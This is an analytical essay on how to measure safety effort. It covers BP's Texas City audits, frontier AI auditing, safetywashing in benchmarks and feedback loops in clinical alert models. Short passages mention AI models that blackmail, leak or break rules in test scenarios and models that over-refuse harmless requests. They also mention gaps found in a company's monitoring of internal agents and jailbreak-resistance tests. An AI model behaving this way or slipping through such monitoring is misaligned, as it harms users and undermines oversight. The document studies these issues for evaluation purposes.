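Maintenance spending was also a misleading measure of safety effort. The refinery increased it by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, much of the increase went on unplanned shutdowns and broken equipment. A neglected plant can therefore seem to be making more effort because its equipment is failing. When an industry benchmark showed that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, managers responded with a goal of cutting spending to close the 25% gap.

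In *Audit Masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined what companies changed after safety audits. They found that the corrective actions dealt mostly with documents and administration and seldom with serious physical hazards. Fixing a document can help, since a wrong procedure can kill someone, but it is also the easiest way to close a finding and the easiest fix for the next auditor to check.

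### Existing, operating and reducing harm

An auditor can ask whether a control exists, whether it operates, and whether it reduces harm. Much of the confusion about audits comes from treating these questions as one. The answers differed for three controls at Texas City.

| Control | Did it exist? | Did it operate on the day? | Could it reduce harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level alarm on the tower | Yes | No, it stayed silent | Probably, if the crew had stopped pumping |
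| Blowdown drum and stack | Yes | Yes, it received the liquid from the relief valves | Not enough, because it was too small and had no flare |
| Safety review before startup, including clearing the area | Yes, as a written policy | No, nobody carried it out | Yes, because most of the dead and injured had no need to be there |

Auditors can answer the first question by reading documents and walking round the site. For the second, they need either a record of use or a test that resembles the emergency. The third is the hardest. An engineer could have calculated before the accident that the drum was too small, but many controls can't be checked that way, and estimating the harm they prevent requires knowing what would have happened without them, which auditors can't observe.

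The same three questions apply to the system that monitors Alder's chatbot for criminal use. An auditor can confirm that the system exists by reading the software, and can test whether it raises alarms and whether staff respond by planting criminal conversations. Neither check would show whether the system reduces harm. An audit report that says Alder "has effective monitoring" could therefore mean that the system exists, that it raises alarms and staff respond, or that it reduces harm.

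### The new audits of AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is a plan for auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, including AI systems that only its own staff use. A test of one released model can miss those systems, much as a check of one refinery unit can miss the trailers parked beside it.

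The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers.
- Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, depends less on the company's word and takes in risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
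- Level 3 would leave auditors with still fewer assumptions to take on trust. As of January 2026, when the paper appeared, it was not yet feasible.
- Level 4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Auditors' access could extend to a model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company might show some material only to a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

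The levels measure how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. A Level 4 audit could show beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. But a company might advertise its level as if it were a safety grade, and customers could easily take it for one.

Governments have begun to ask for outside audits too. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

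The auditors' deadline therefore falls a month before the one for the standards. This may not matter much, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, which will reveal little about how much the auditor may see, how long the work will last or who will read the findings. The Baker Panel thought BP's one-week audits may well have satisfied the federal audit requirement, but doubted that they could give BP adequate assurance about its refineries.

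### Would deeper access be enough?

Texas City is a strong case for deeper access, because so much of the evidence was already inside the company. The Board's investigators reviewed more than 30,000 documents, conducted 370 interviews, tested instruments and examined five years of startup data. A routine audit could not be that thorough, but an auditor could have found the overfilling in a few startup records and learned from the maintenance staff about the faulty gauge, which managers knew about before the startup.

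In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that reviewers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring's coverage.

Brundage and colleagues also propose remedies for several weaknesses in BP's audits. BP relied almost entirely on its own employees as auditors and gave them no formal auditing training. The plan calls for independent experts and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. BP audited process safety every three years, so after the March 2004 audit the next was not due until 2007, even though three people died at the refinery between that audit and the explosion. Under the plan, a serious incident would trigger a new review. Auditors could also choose their own measures, so that a company couldn't restrict them to its most flattering ones.

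Sceptics doubt that access solves the underlying problem. Mökander draws on the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" that mainly provides comfort. Mökander sees some value in this because regular, open procedures can help parties with competing interests trust one another. But he also warns that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which wastes resources and creates a false sense of security. At Texas City, the people with that false sense of security were the ones deciding whether to intervene.

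Giving auditors more access may even strengthen their preference for paperwork. An auditor with ten times as many documents and the same number of weeks will probably spend more of that time reading. Written policies are easy to find and compare with a standard. It is much harder to credit a company for an engineer who regularly refuses to approve rushed releases, or to notice that such an engineer has left. A small company with careful staff and few written rules could do worse in an audit than a large company whose staff ignore its excellent rules.

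Access also does not ensure that anyone acts. In February 2005, a month before the explosion, refinery managers told senior BP executives about the employees' fears, the previous year's deaths and the overdue repairs. The executives, who were considering how much of a planned 25% cut in capital spending to restore, therefore knew the refinery was in trouble without a better audit. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full audit reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. This makes bad news harder to ignore, but a board can still delay acting on it.

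The objection about paperwork is the easiest of these to answer, because auditors can test safeguards directly. At Texas City, they could have raised the liquid in the tower's alarm chamber and checked whether the alarm sounded. At an AI company, they can plant a dangerous request and time the response. Failure to act on findings is harder to fix, but the next auditor can at least repeat the test instead of accepting a record that the problem was resolved.

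## Safety benchmarks that largely record capability

Outsiders can run a benchmark without seeing a company's records, so benchmarks avoid some of the weaknesses of audits. Anyone with access to two chatbots can ask both the same questions and compare the scores. It is harder to tell whether the higher score reflects more safety effort or a more capable model.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely safety scores follow capability. The title is their term for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. The models they tested are now far behind the best ones, but later researchers have built on the method and checked several of the findings.

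### Turning capability into one number

Ren and colleagues began with a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability tests, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense.

Raw scores on different tests aren't comparable, because a gain of five points may be large on one test and trivial on another. The researchers therefore standardised the scores on each test by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. A model one standard deviation above average then scores 1, whatever the test.

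Next they combined the 12 columns into one using the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out as much as possible when the squares of the weights add up to one. If $B$ is the standardised table and $w$ is the list of 12 weights, the models' capability scores are $Bw$. When most tests rank the models similarly, the weights are similar and the score is close to a plain average. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

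This one component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. A simple case shows where such a figure comes from. If all 12 tests correlated with one another at the same level $r$, the first component's share would be

$$\frac{1 + 11r}{12}.$$

The average correlation between the capability tests was 0.675, which gives a share of 70%. This share mostly reflects how closely the capability tests agree with one another, and the calculation does not yet include any safety benchmark. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a share of 79.4% for a more recent set of frontier models, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to older models.

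The last step was to compare each model's place in the capability ranking with its place on a safety benchmark. Spearman's rank correlation does this with the formula

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are one place out, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

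### High, low and negative correlations

The study reports its correlations as percentages, including 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI grader marks a model's answers in conversation, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The table gives these and some of the other results as decimals. A higher safety score always means a safer result.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
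|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.332 |
| GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated text designed to defeat refusals | −0.284 |
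| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation with capability below 0.4 as low. About half the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability, some of them more closely than capability tests typically correlate with one another. MT-Bench scores also had a correlation of 0.798 with the computing power used to train a model, so a high score partly reflects spending on computing power rather than on safety.

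How closely a calibration benchmark tracks accuracy can depend heavily on the metric. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but always claims to be 80% sure, while another is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 60% sure. The second is perfectly calibrated, but the first has the better Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better. The first scores 0.10 and the second 0.24, because the Brier score also penalises wrong answers. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.201.

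WMDP is no better than ETHICS as a proxy for safety effort. Its correlation of −0.875 with capability means that the score largely records capability in reverse, so a tiny model that knows no biology looks very safe. Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, and they are right that a company can't raise its score by building a stronger model. Benchmarks with correlations nearer zero deserve more attention as proxies for effort. They include the measure of calibration error and a test, with a correlation of 0.161, of whether a model keeps to its rules when a user tries to trick it into breaking them. Even there, a low correlation doesn't establish that the benchmark measures effort, because a score made of random noise would have one too.

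### How far to trust the study

Twenty-six models is a small sample. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval around MT-Bench's correlation of 0.787 would run from about 0.57 to 0.90, and the interval around the −0.284 for GCG attacks would include zero. The true uncertainty is larger, since eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

The sample also ran from very small models to large ones, which raises correlations. Frontier companies' models are closer together in capability. If the spread in capability were half as wide and everything else stayed the same, MT-Bench's correlation of 0.787 would fall to about 0.54. The study is therefore stronger evidence about differences between weak and strong models than about differences between companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.

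Some of these may not have been safety benchmarks at all. Chatbot Arena measures what users like. A year later, *PropensityBench* (2025) used the same leaderboard to measure general capability, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 with its own safety score, which reflects whether models choose dangerous actions. QuALITY is a reading test that researchers had borrowed for experiments on supervising AI systems. Without such tests, the finding that "about half" of safety benchmarks track capability would be less striking. However, companies and researchers did present results on them as safety work, and the study set out to criticise that practice.

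### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) partly confirmed the result in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using a larger test of 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so better scores on one kind of test tended to come with worse scores on the other.

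The two studies seem to disagree about whether bias benchmarks measure capability, which Ren and colleagues had thought they mostly don't. BBQ, a set of short stories followed by questions that invite a stereotype, may partly explain the disagreement. In half of the stories the right answer is that the reader can't tell, and in the other half the text supplies the answer. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the first half had a correlation of −0.373 with capability, while scores on the second half, where the model mainly has to read carefully, had a correlation of 0.768. They warned that companies were reporting the second half as a safety result. Desai and colleagues found that overall accuracy on BBQ behaves more like a reasoning score than a bias score, and that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

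More capable models still do little better on tests of what models do, as opposed to what they know. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which examines how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more.

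Some of these correlations vary widely with the choice of models and metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One benchmark, R-Judge, gives a model records of what agents did and scores how well it identifies the unsafe ones. The share of harmless records that models correctly judged harmless correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. Accuracy averaged over harmless and unsafe records still correlated at 0.71 across those 20 models. Claims that a benchmark "tracks capability" should therefore specify the metric and the models.

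There is also no single safety score equivalent to the first component for capability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models. They needed three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Averaging the eight benchmarks would count refusal several times, and a developer could raise the average with little effort by making its model refuse more requests of every kind, which would make the model less useful.

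### Passing because the model can't do the task

Pass-or-fail scoring makes it harder to separate safety from capability, because a model can pass either because it detected the danger and stopped or because it couldn't interpret the request. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail scores. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

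In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these cases for agents that operate a phone. They collected 700 moments at which the next tap matters. In one, a user has asked for a song that requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user, and the unsafe one is to subscribe. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant also does no harm, but it hasn't shown any judgement.

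A pass-or-fail test of whether agents avoid the unsafe action would give AutoGLM 9B (90.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (92.1%) almost the same score, even though AutoGLM took the safe action in only 19.0% of cases and Claude did in 57.9%. In most of the remaining cases, AutoGLM did nothing useful. Across the eight agents in the study, general skill at using a phone correlated at 0.91 with taking any relevant action, but at only 0.24 with choosing safely among those actions. Eight agents are too few to estimate the second correlation precisely.

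### Why subtracting capability doesn't reveal effort

If capability predicts much of a safety score, an obvious remedy is to subtract the prediction. One would fit a line that predicts companies' safety scores from their capability scores, then treat each company's height above the line as its safety effort. A company would get no credit for a high safety score that its capability fully explains.

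The trouble is that effort and capability probably go together, because the richest companies can afford more of both. Let $E$ be a company's safety effort and $C$ its capability, both standardised, with a correlation of $r$ across companies. Then

$$E = rC + e, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(e) = 1 - r^2.$$

Subtracting what capability predicts removes $rC$ and leaves $e$. If the correlation is 0.8, only 1 − 0.64 = 36% of the variance in effort remains. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but even a correlation of 0.5 would leave only 75%.

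Subtracting the effort that capability predicts can reverse a ranking, even if the benchmark measures effort perfectly. Suppose Alder is two standard deviations above the average company in both effort and capability, while Birch is half a standard deviation above average in effort and exactly average in capability. Capability predicts an effort of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for Alder and 0 for Birch, so the subtraction leaves Alder with 0.4 and Birch with 0.5. Birch then appears to make more effort, although Alder's effort is actually 1.5 standard deviations higher.

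Even with this perfect benchmark, the remainder would correlate with real effort at only 0.6. Real scores also contain noise, which the subtraction doesn't remove. If the noise had as much variance as the effort left after the subtraction, the correlation would drop to 0.42.

Statisticians call it over-adjustment to control for a variable that carries part of the effect they want to measure. For example, Alder's safety team might teach its model to check its own answers, which would also raise the model's scores on mathematics and medicine. Subtracting capability from the safety score would then remove some of the team's achievement. But without that subtraction, a company gets credit for safety work whenever it trains a bigger model. The right amount to subtract depends on how much capability raises the safety score by itself, which a correlation can't measure.

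The remainder also contains everything else that affects the score. A single capability number leaves out specialisation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. On a safety benchmark full of coding tasks, a model's particular skill at coding could remain after general capability is subtracted and be mistaken for safety effort. Desai and colleagues found that the scoring method matters too, since benchmarks that use an AI grader tend to rank models similarly, whatever the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

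Wang and colleagues tried a version of the subtraction on models from several developers, adjusting for general knowledge. Models still differed by developer in how often they avoided blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, and in how well they resisted attempts to talk them out of refusing. The effect sizes were 0.34 and 0.57, on a scale from 0 (the developer explains none of the variation) to 1 (the developer explains all of it). A difference that recurs across a developer's models is more informative than one model's adjusted score, and safety effort is a plausible cause. But each developer contributed only a few models, general knowledge is an incomplete measure of an agent's capability, and the researchers say that none of these findings is causal.

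Alder could make a better comparison by testing the same model before and after safety training, because the model's original capability couldn't then explain the difference. Ren and colleagues discuss requiring this comparison but doubt that the requirement would last, because researchers have dropped similar rules once a benchmark became popular. Outsiders also seldom have the earlier version, although xAI reported giving outside testers a version of Grok 4 without safety training. An auditor could demand the same access. The comparison would show what the training achieved, but the auditor would still need payroll and computing records to determine what it cost.

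### What benchmark developers think their tests are for

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. The interviewees described the benchmarks' intended uses as measuring progress, comparing models and holding companies to account. Several didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks in these ways, or at all. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it.

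Those who worked in industry based their own safety decisions on internal tests, records of real conversations, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), rather than relying on published benchmarks. A company could therefore spend heavily on evaluating safety without improving any public score. Researchers who test a model on its own also miss safeguards outside it, such as Alder's filter.

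Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. He estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes, because public questions soon end up in AI companies' training data. Another had planned to maintain a benchmark but lost the incentive after receiving no feedback. Old benchmarks can therefore stay in use after models have learned the answers, which gives companies another way to score well without doing safety work.

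Li and colleagues acknowledge that interviews with five people, recruited mainly through professional contacts and social media, can't show how common these experiences are. But the interviews suggest that a public benchmark score can have little connection to the work companies rely on to decide whether a product is safe.

### Safety that comes with capability

Some readers will object that safety gained through capability is still safety. Suppose people ask Alder's chatbot 100,000 questions a year about drug doses, and a more capable model cuts its error rate from 5% to 2%. That is 3,000 fewer wrong answers a year, and some patients are better off whether the improvement came from a safety team or from a larger training run.

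The objection is right about outcomes. But the fall in errors is no evidence of separate safety effort, because Alder gave up nothing extra to achieve it. It would have trained the larger model anyway to sell better answers. If Alder had held back its chatbot for two months until the error rate fell, the delay would count as effort. Since the benchmark score would be the same either way, the evidence of that effort would be the release date and the lost sales.

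A model that improves on one kind of harm is not necessarily safer overall. The WMDP results suggest that the same increase in capability that helps a model get drug doses right can also make it more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. Ren and colleagues accept that capability improves some safety properties but argue that overall risk need not fall.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' own summary of the study, doesn't treat a high correlation between safety scores and capability as bad in itself. It says the ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that those properties improve as models do. Researchers would then move to the problems that remain. If a safety team discovered such a technique and every company adopted it, the benchmark would then track capability closely, and its scores wouldn't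 show the years of work behind the discovery.

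## Hospital warning systems that look worse when they work

A hospital warning system is harder to score than a chatbot's answers to a benchmark, because staff act on its alerts and change what happens to the patients. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) describes one such system, the Advanced Alert Monitor. Every hour, it estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. If the risk exceeds 5%, it sends an alert, and staff may start a rescue treatment after reviewing the case.

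*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a patient who has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model predicts that the patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously within six hours. Staff give fluids and a steroid, and the pressure stays normal. A standard evaluation then counts the prediction as a false alarm because it didn't come true.

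In *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out that the more a model and the resulting treatment improve outcomes, the faster the model appears to degrade. Researchers often call such treatments, which the model does not account for, "confounding medical interventions". In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues prefer "interfering", because the prediction is not strictly a confounder, which would be a factor that separately influences both the treatment and the outcome.

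### How saving patients lowers the score

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and its warning system flags 100 of them. If nobody responded to the alerts, 50 of the 100 would deteriorate, and so would 20 of the other 900. Treatment prompted by the alerts keeps 25 of those 50 from deteriorating.

| | If nobody had responded | As the hospital records it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, patient deteriorates | 50 | 25 |
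| Alert, patient stays well | 50 | 75 |
| No alert, patient deteriorates | 20 | 20 |
| No alert, patient stays well | 880 | 880 |
| Precision: share of alerts followed by deterioration | 50% | 25% |
| Sensitivity: share of deteriorating patients who had an alert | 71% | 56% |
| Specificity: share of patients staying well who had no alert | 94.6% | 92.1% |
| Negative predictive value: share of patients without an alert who stay well | 97.8% | 97.8% |

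The alarm would score 50% for precision and 71% for sensitivity if staff ignored every alert, but zero on both if they saved all 50 patients.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the distortion using a real model's predictions of which past patients would deteriorate. They altered the patients' records to imitate extra treatment, then measured the model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. As the simulated treatment became more common and more effective, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the predictions did not change. It can fall below 0.5 because staff prevent deterioration in patients with high scores, so those who still deteriorate tend to have low scores.

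But a poor score is not evidence that a warning system works, because a much worse alarm could produce the same score. If only 25 of the 100 flagged patients would ever have deteriorated, and the treatment did nothing, the hospital would again count 25 deteriorations after an alert and 20 without one. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest checking how closely staff follow the alerts, because if they follow them closely, poor apparent accuracy could be a sign of success. That check would help rule out alerts that staff ignore, but staff can follow an alert closely and still give a useless treatment.

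If we assume only that the treatment harms nobody, we can infer from the record that between 25 and 100 of the flagged patients would have deteriorated without a response. The true precision is therefore between 25% and 100%, and the true sensitivity is between 56% and 83%. Narrowing these ranges requires information about the treatment.

Treatment decisions can also make a model look better than it is. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, a hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with lung failure a 9% chance, so staff don't offer ECMO, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks accurate, even if ECMO would have saved the patient.

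### Recovering the true values

Ansari and colleagues correct the record by estimating how many patients would have deteriorated without the alarm. Let $D$ stand for deterioration, $A$ for an alert and $\bar{A}$ for no alert, and let $CE(M)$ be the change that the alarm causes in the overall chance of deterioration. Then

$$\text{precision} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(A)},$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{P(D \mid \bar{A})\,P(\bar{A})}{P(D) - CE(M)}.$$

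In the example, 45 of the 1,000 patients deteriorated and the alarm prevented 25 more cases, so $P(D)$ is 0.045 and $CE(M)$ is −0.025. The corrected precision is 0.25 + 0.025/0.1 = 50%. The corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.020/0.070 = 71%. A similar formula for specificity gives 0.88/0.93 = 94.6%.

The hard part is finding $CE(M)$, because the hospital's record doesn't show who would have deteriorated. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the treatment. They multiply the treatment's average effect on the patients who receive it by the share of patients who receive it, then subtract the same product for the period before the alarm. Suppose staff treated 40 patients in 1,000 before the alarm and 90 afterwards, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of those who get it. Then

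$$CE(M) = (-0.5 \times 0.09) - (-0.5 \times 0.04) = -0.025.$$

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The alarm changes care only by sending alerts. If staff find its silence reassuring and check the other 900 patients less often, the formulas no longer hold.
- The alerts change outcomes only through the treatment that the hospital has counted. If they also lead nurses to visit more often, and the visits help, the hospital has to count the visits too.
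- The hospital knows how much the treatment helps the patients who receive it. To estimate this from ordinary records, it must have measured everything important that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and it can't test whether it has.
- Nothing else has changed how many patients staff treat.
- Each patient gets a single prediction, and the outcome is either yes or no.

The last of these excludes systems like the Advanced Alert Monitor, which makes a new prediction every hour. Schuler and colleagues explain that once the first alert has prompted treatment, the patient's later measurements, scores and outcomes all depend on that treatment.

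A hospital could avoid estimating the treatment's effect by using the deterioration rate from before it installed the alarm. If 70 in 1,000 patients deteriorated then, the alarm has apparently prevented 25 cases. But this works only if patients and their care haven't otherwise changed. If the earlier records came from a bad winter when 90 in 1,000 deteriorated, the same calculation would put the alarm's precision at 70%.

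Ansari and colleagues can relax the assumption that nothing else has changed. Suppose a hospital already using the alarm adopts a new blood test that prompts the same treatment, so some patients without an alert now get treated too. The hospital can run the alarm on its old records, find the patients who would not have triggered an alert, and use their deterioration rate in the formulas instead of the current rate. It still has to know the treatment's effect.

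Negative predictive value needs no correction if the alarm changes care only through its alerts, because the 900 patients without an alert then get the care they would have had anyway. Feng and colleagues warn that the observed value can be too high, but they are asking how well the model predicts outcomes under one particular treatment, such as discharge without a follow-up appointment. Doctors tend to give that treatment to patients at lower risk, who then do better than the whole group would have done under it. Ansari and colleagues instead compare the alarm with ordinary care, in which doctors already choose whom to treat.

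To test the correction, Ansari and colleagues simulated a million patients and 100 clinicians. When the alarm raised the chance of treatment by 0.16, the relative bias was about 40% in observed sensitivity and about 65% in observed precision. A relative bias of 65% would make a true precision of 50% look like 17.5%. The corrected values stayed close to the true ones in all four scenarios, including one where something else also encouraged treatment.

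The simulations are good evidence that the algebra works, but a weak test of whether a hospital could use it. In every scenario, the simulated clinicians ignored information that only they could see, such as how ill a patient looked. Real clinicians use such information, and when they give a treatment to sicker patients, it can seem less effective than it is.

The resulting error can be modest. If the hospital in the example believed the treatment saved 60% of the patients who got it, instead of 50%, it would calculate a precision of 55%. Ansari and colleagues show that the error shrinks as the alarm adds fewer treatments per alert. It almost vanishes for a full intensive care unit, where alerts affect who gets a bed but not how many patients do. This result holds only if the hospital misjudges the treatment's effect equally before and after the alarm, which is doubtful because an alarm changes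 how staff choose whom to treat.

### Withholding alerts at random

A hospital could avoid most of these assumptions by hiding a random selection of alerts from staff. It would then see what happened to flagged patients when nobody responded. In the example, about half of them would deteriorate, which is the alarm's true precision.

Some of the patients whose alerts are withheld would have benefited from a response. The hospital would have to withhold about 96 alerts to estimate a precision of 50% to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. About 48 of those patients would deteriorate, and treatment would have saved 24 of them. If the hospital withheld one alert in ten, it would need 9,600 patients to reach 96 withheld alerts.

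It takes fewer patients to find out whether alerts affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If the bad outcome occurs at rate $a_0$ in one group and $a_1$ in the other, they estimate that each group needs

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2(a_0+a_1)-(a_0+a_1)^2}{2(a_0-a_1)^2}$$

cases for a test at the usual 5% significance level. With rates of 50% and 25%, that is 29 flagged patients per group. A test of this size would detect the difference only about half the time, and raising the chance to 80% would take about 58 per group. If the treatment saved five patients in every 50 instead of 25, the formula would give 767. Gower-Winter and Krempl warn that small effects may be undetectable in practice when cases are scarce, expensive or unethical to collect.

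Withholding alerts is easiest to justify when a hospital first installs an alarm and nobody knows whether it helps. It becomes harder once the alarm is part of standard care, but the hospital still needs to know whether accuracy is declining. Ansari and colleagues compare withholding alerts to a randomised trial that never ends. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use the model or go without it, but note that such trials are often costly and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions the difficulty of withholding a model from some patients as one reason researchers have looked for ways to use data that the model has already influenced.

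### Using only untreated patients

One simple way to evaluate a warning model with existing data is to leave out everyone who received the treatment. This gives the right result if staff chose whom to treat at random, but they usually treat the sickest patients first. The remaining patients are healthier and more alike, so a good model distinguishes between them less accurately.

Weighting can make up for some of the missing patients. The hospital estimates each patient's chance of treatment from their records and counts an untreated patient whose chance was $p$ as $1/(1-p)$ patients. An untreated patient who had an 80% chance of treatment counts as five, standing in for four similar patients who were treated.

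Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, tested both methods on simulated data in which half the patients received an effective treatment. The table gives the average AUROC across 10,000 repetitions.

| How staff chose whom to treat | True value | Ignoring treatment | Untreated patients only | Untreated patients, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
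| At random | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| More often at higher risk | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Nearly always above 18% risk | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Partly on a strong risk factor missing from the data | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Weighting worked well when staff tended to treat high-risk patients, but when they followed a strict threshold, it did worse than ignoring treatment. Almost nobody above the threshold went untreated, so the estimates relied on a few unusual patients to represent everyone else and varied widely.

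The missing risk factor distorted another measure even more, the ratio of actual to predicted bad outcomes. The true ratio was 1.00. Ignoring treatment gave 0.76, which makes the model seem to overestimate risk somewhat. Weighting the data to correct for treatment gave 0.38, even further from the true ratio.

Feng and colleagues add that an accurate model is more likely to cause the threshold problem. If staff trust the alarm and treat everyone it flags, there are no untreated flagged patients left to weight, so weighting is least useful for the alarms that staff follow most closely.

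### Using both arms of a trial

Some hospitals have randomised data because they have run a trial of the treatment. To measure how well a model predicts outcomes without treatment, researchers normally use only the control group, which avoids bias but wastes the data from treated patients. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) shows when including treated patients biases the estimate and how to include them without bias.

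The naive approach is to calculate a model's AUROC in each arm and average the two, weighting each arm by its share of patients. Suppose model 1 comes out ahead of model 2. Chen and colleagues' proof shows that model 2 is actually the better one if

$$\text{model 1's apparent lead} < \frac{\pi}{\mu_1(1-\mu_1)}\,(\sigma_1-\sigma_2).$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of patients in the treatment arm and $\mu_1$ is the share of treated patients who have the bad outcome. Each $\sigma$ is the covariance between a patient's rank under a model, from 0 for the lowest risk to 1 for the highest, and the change in that patient's risk from treatment. That change is negative when treatment helps, so $\sigma$ is low for a model that gives its highest scores to the patients whom treatment helps most.

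If half the patients receive the treatment and 20% of those have the bad outcome, the fraction is 0.5/0.16, or 3.125. If $\sigma$ is 0 for model 1 and −0.02 for model 2, naive pooling picks the wrong model whenever model 1's apparent lead is below 0.0625.

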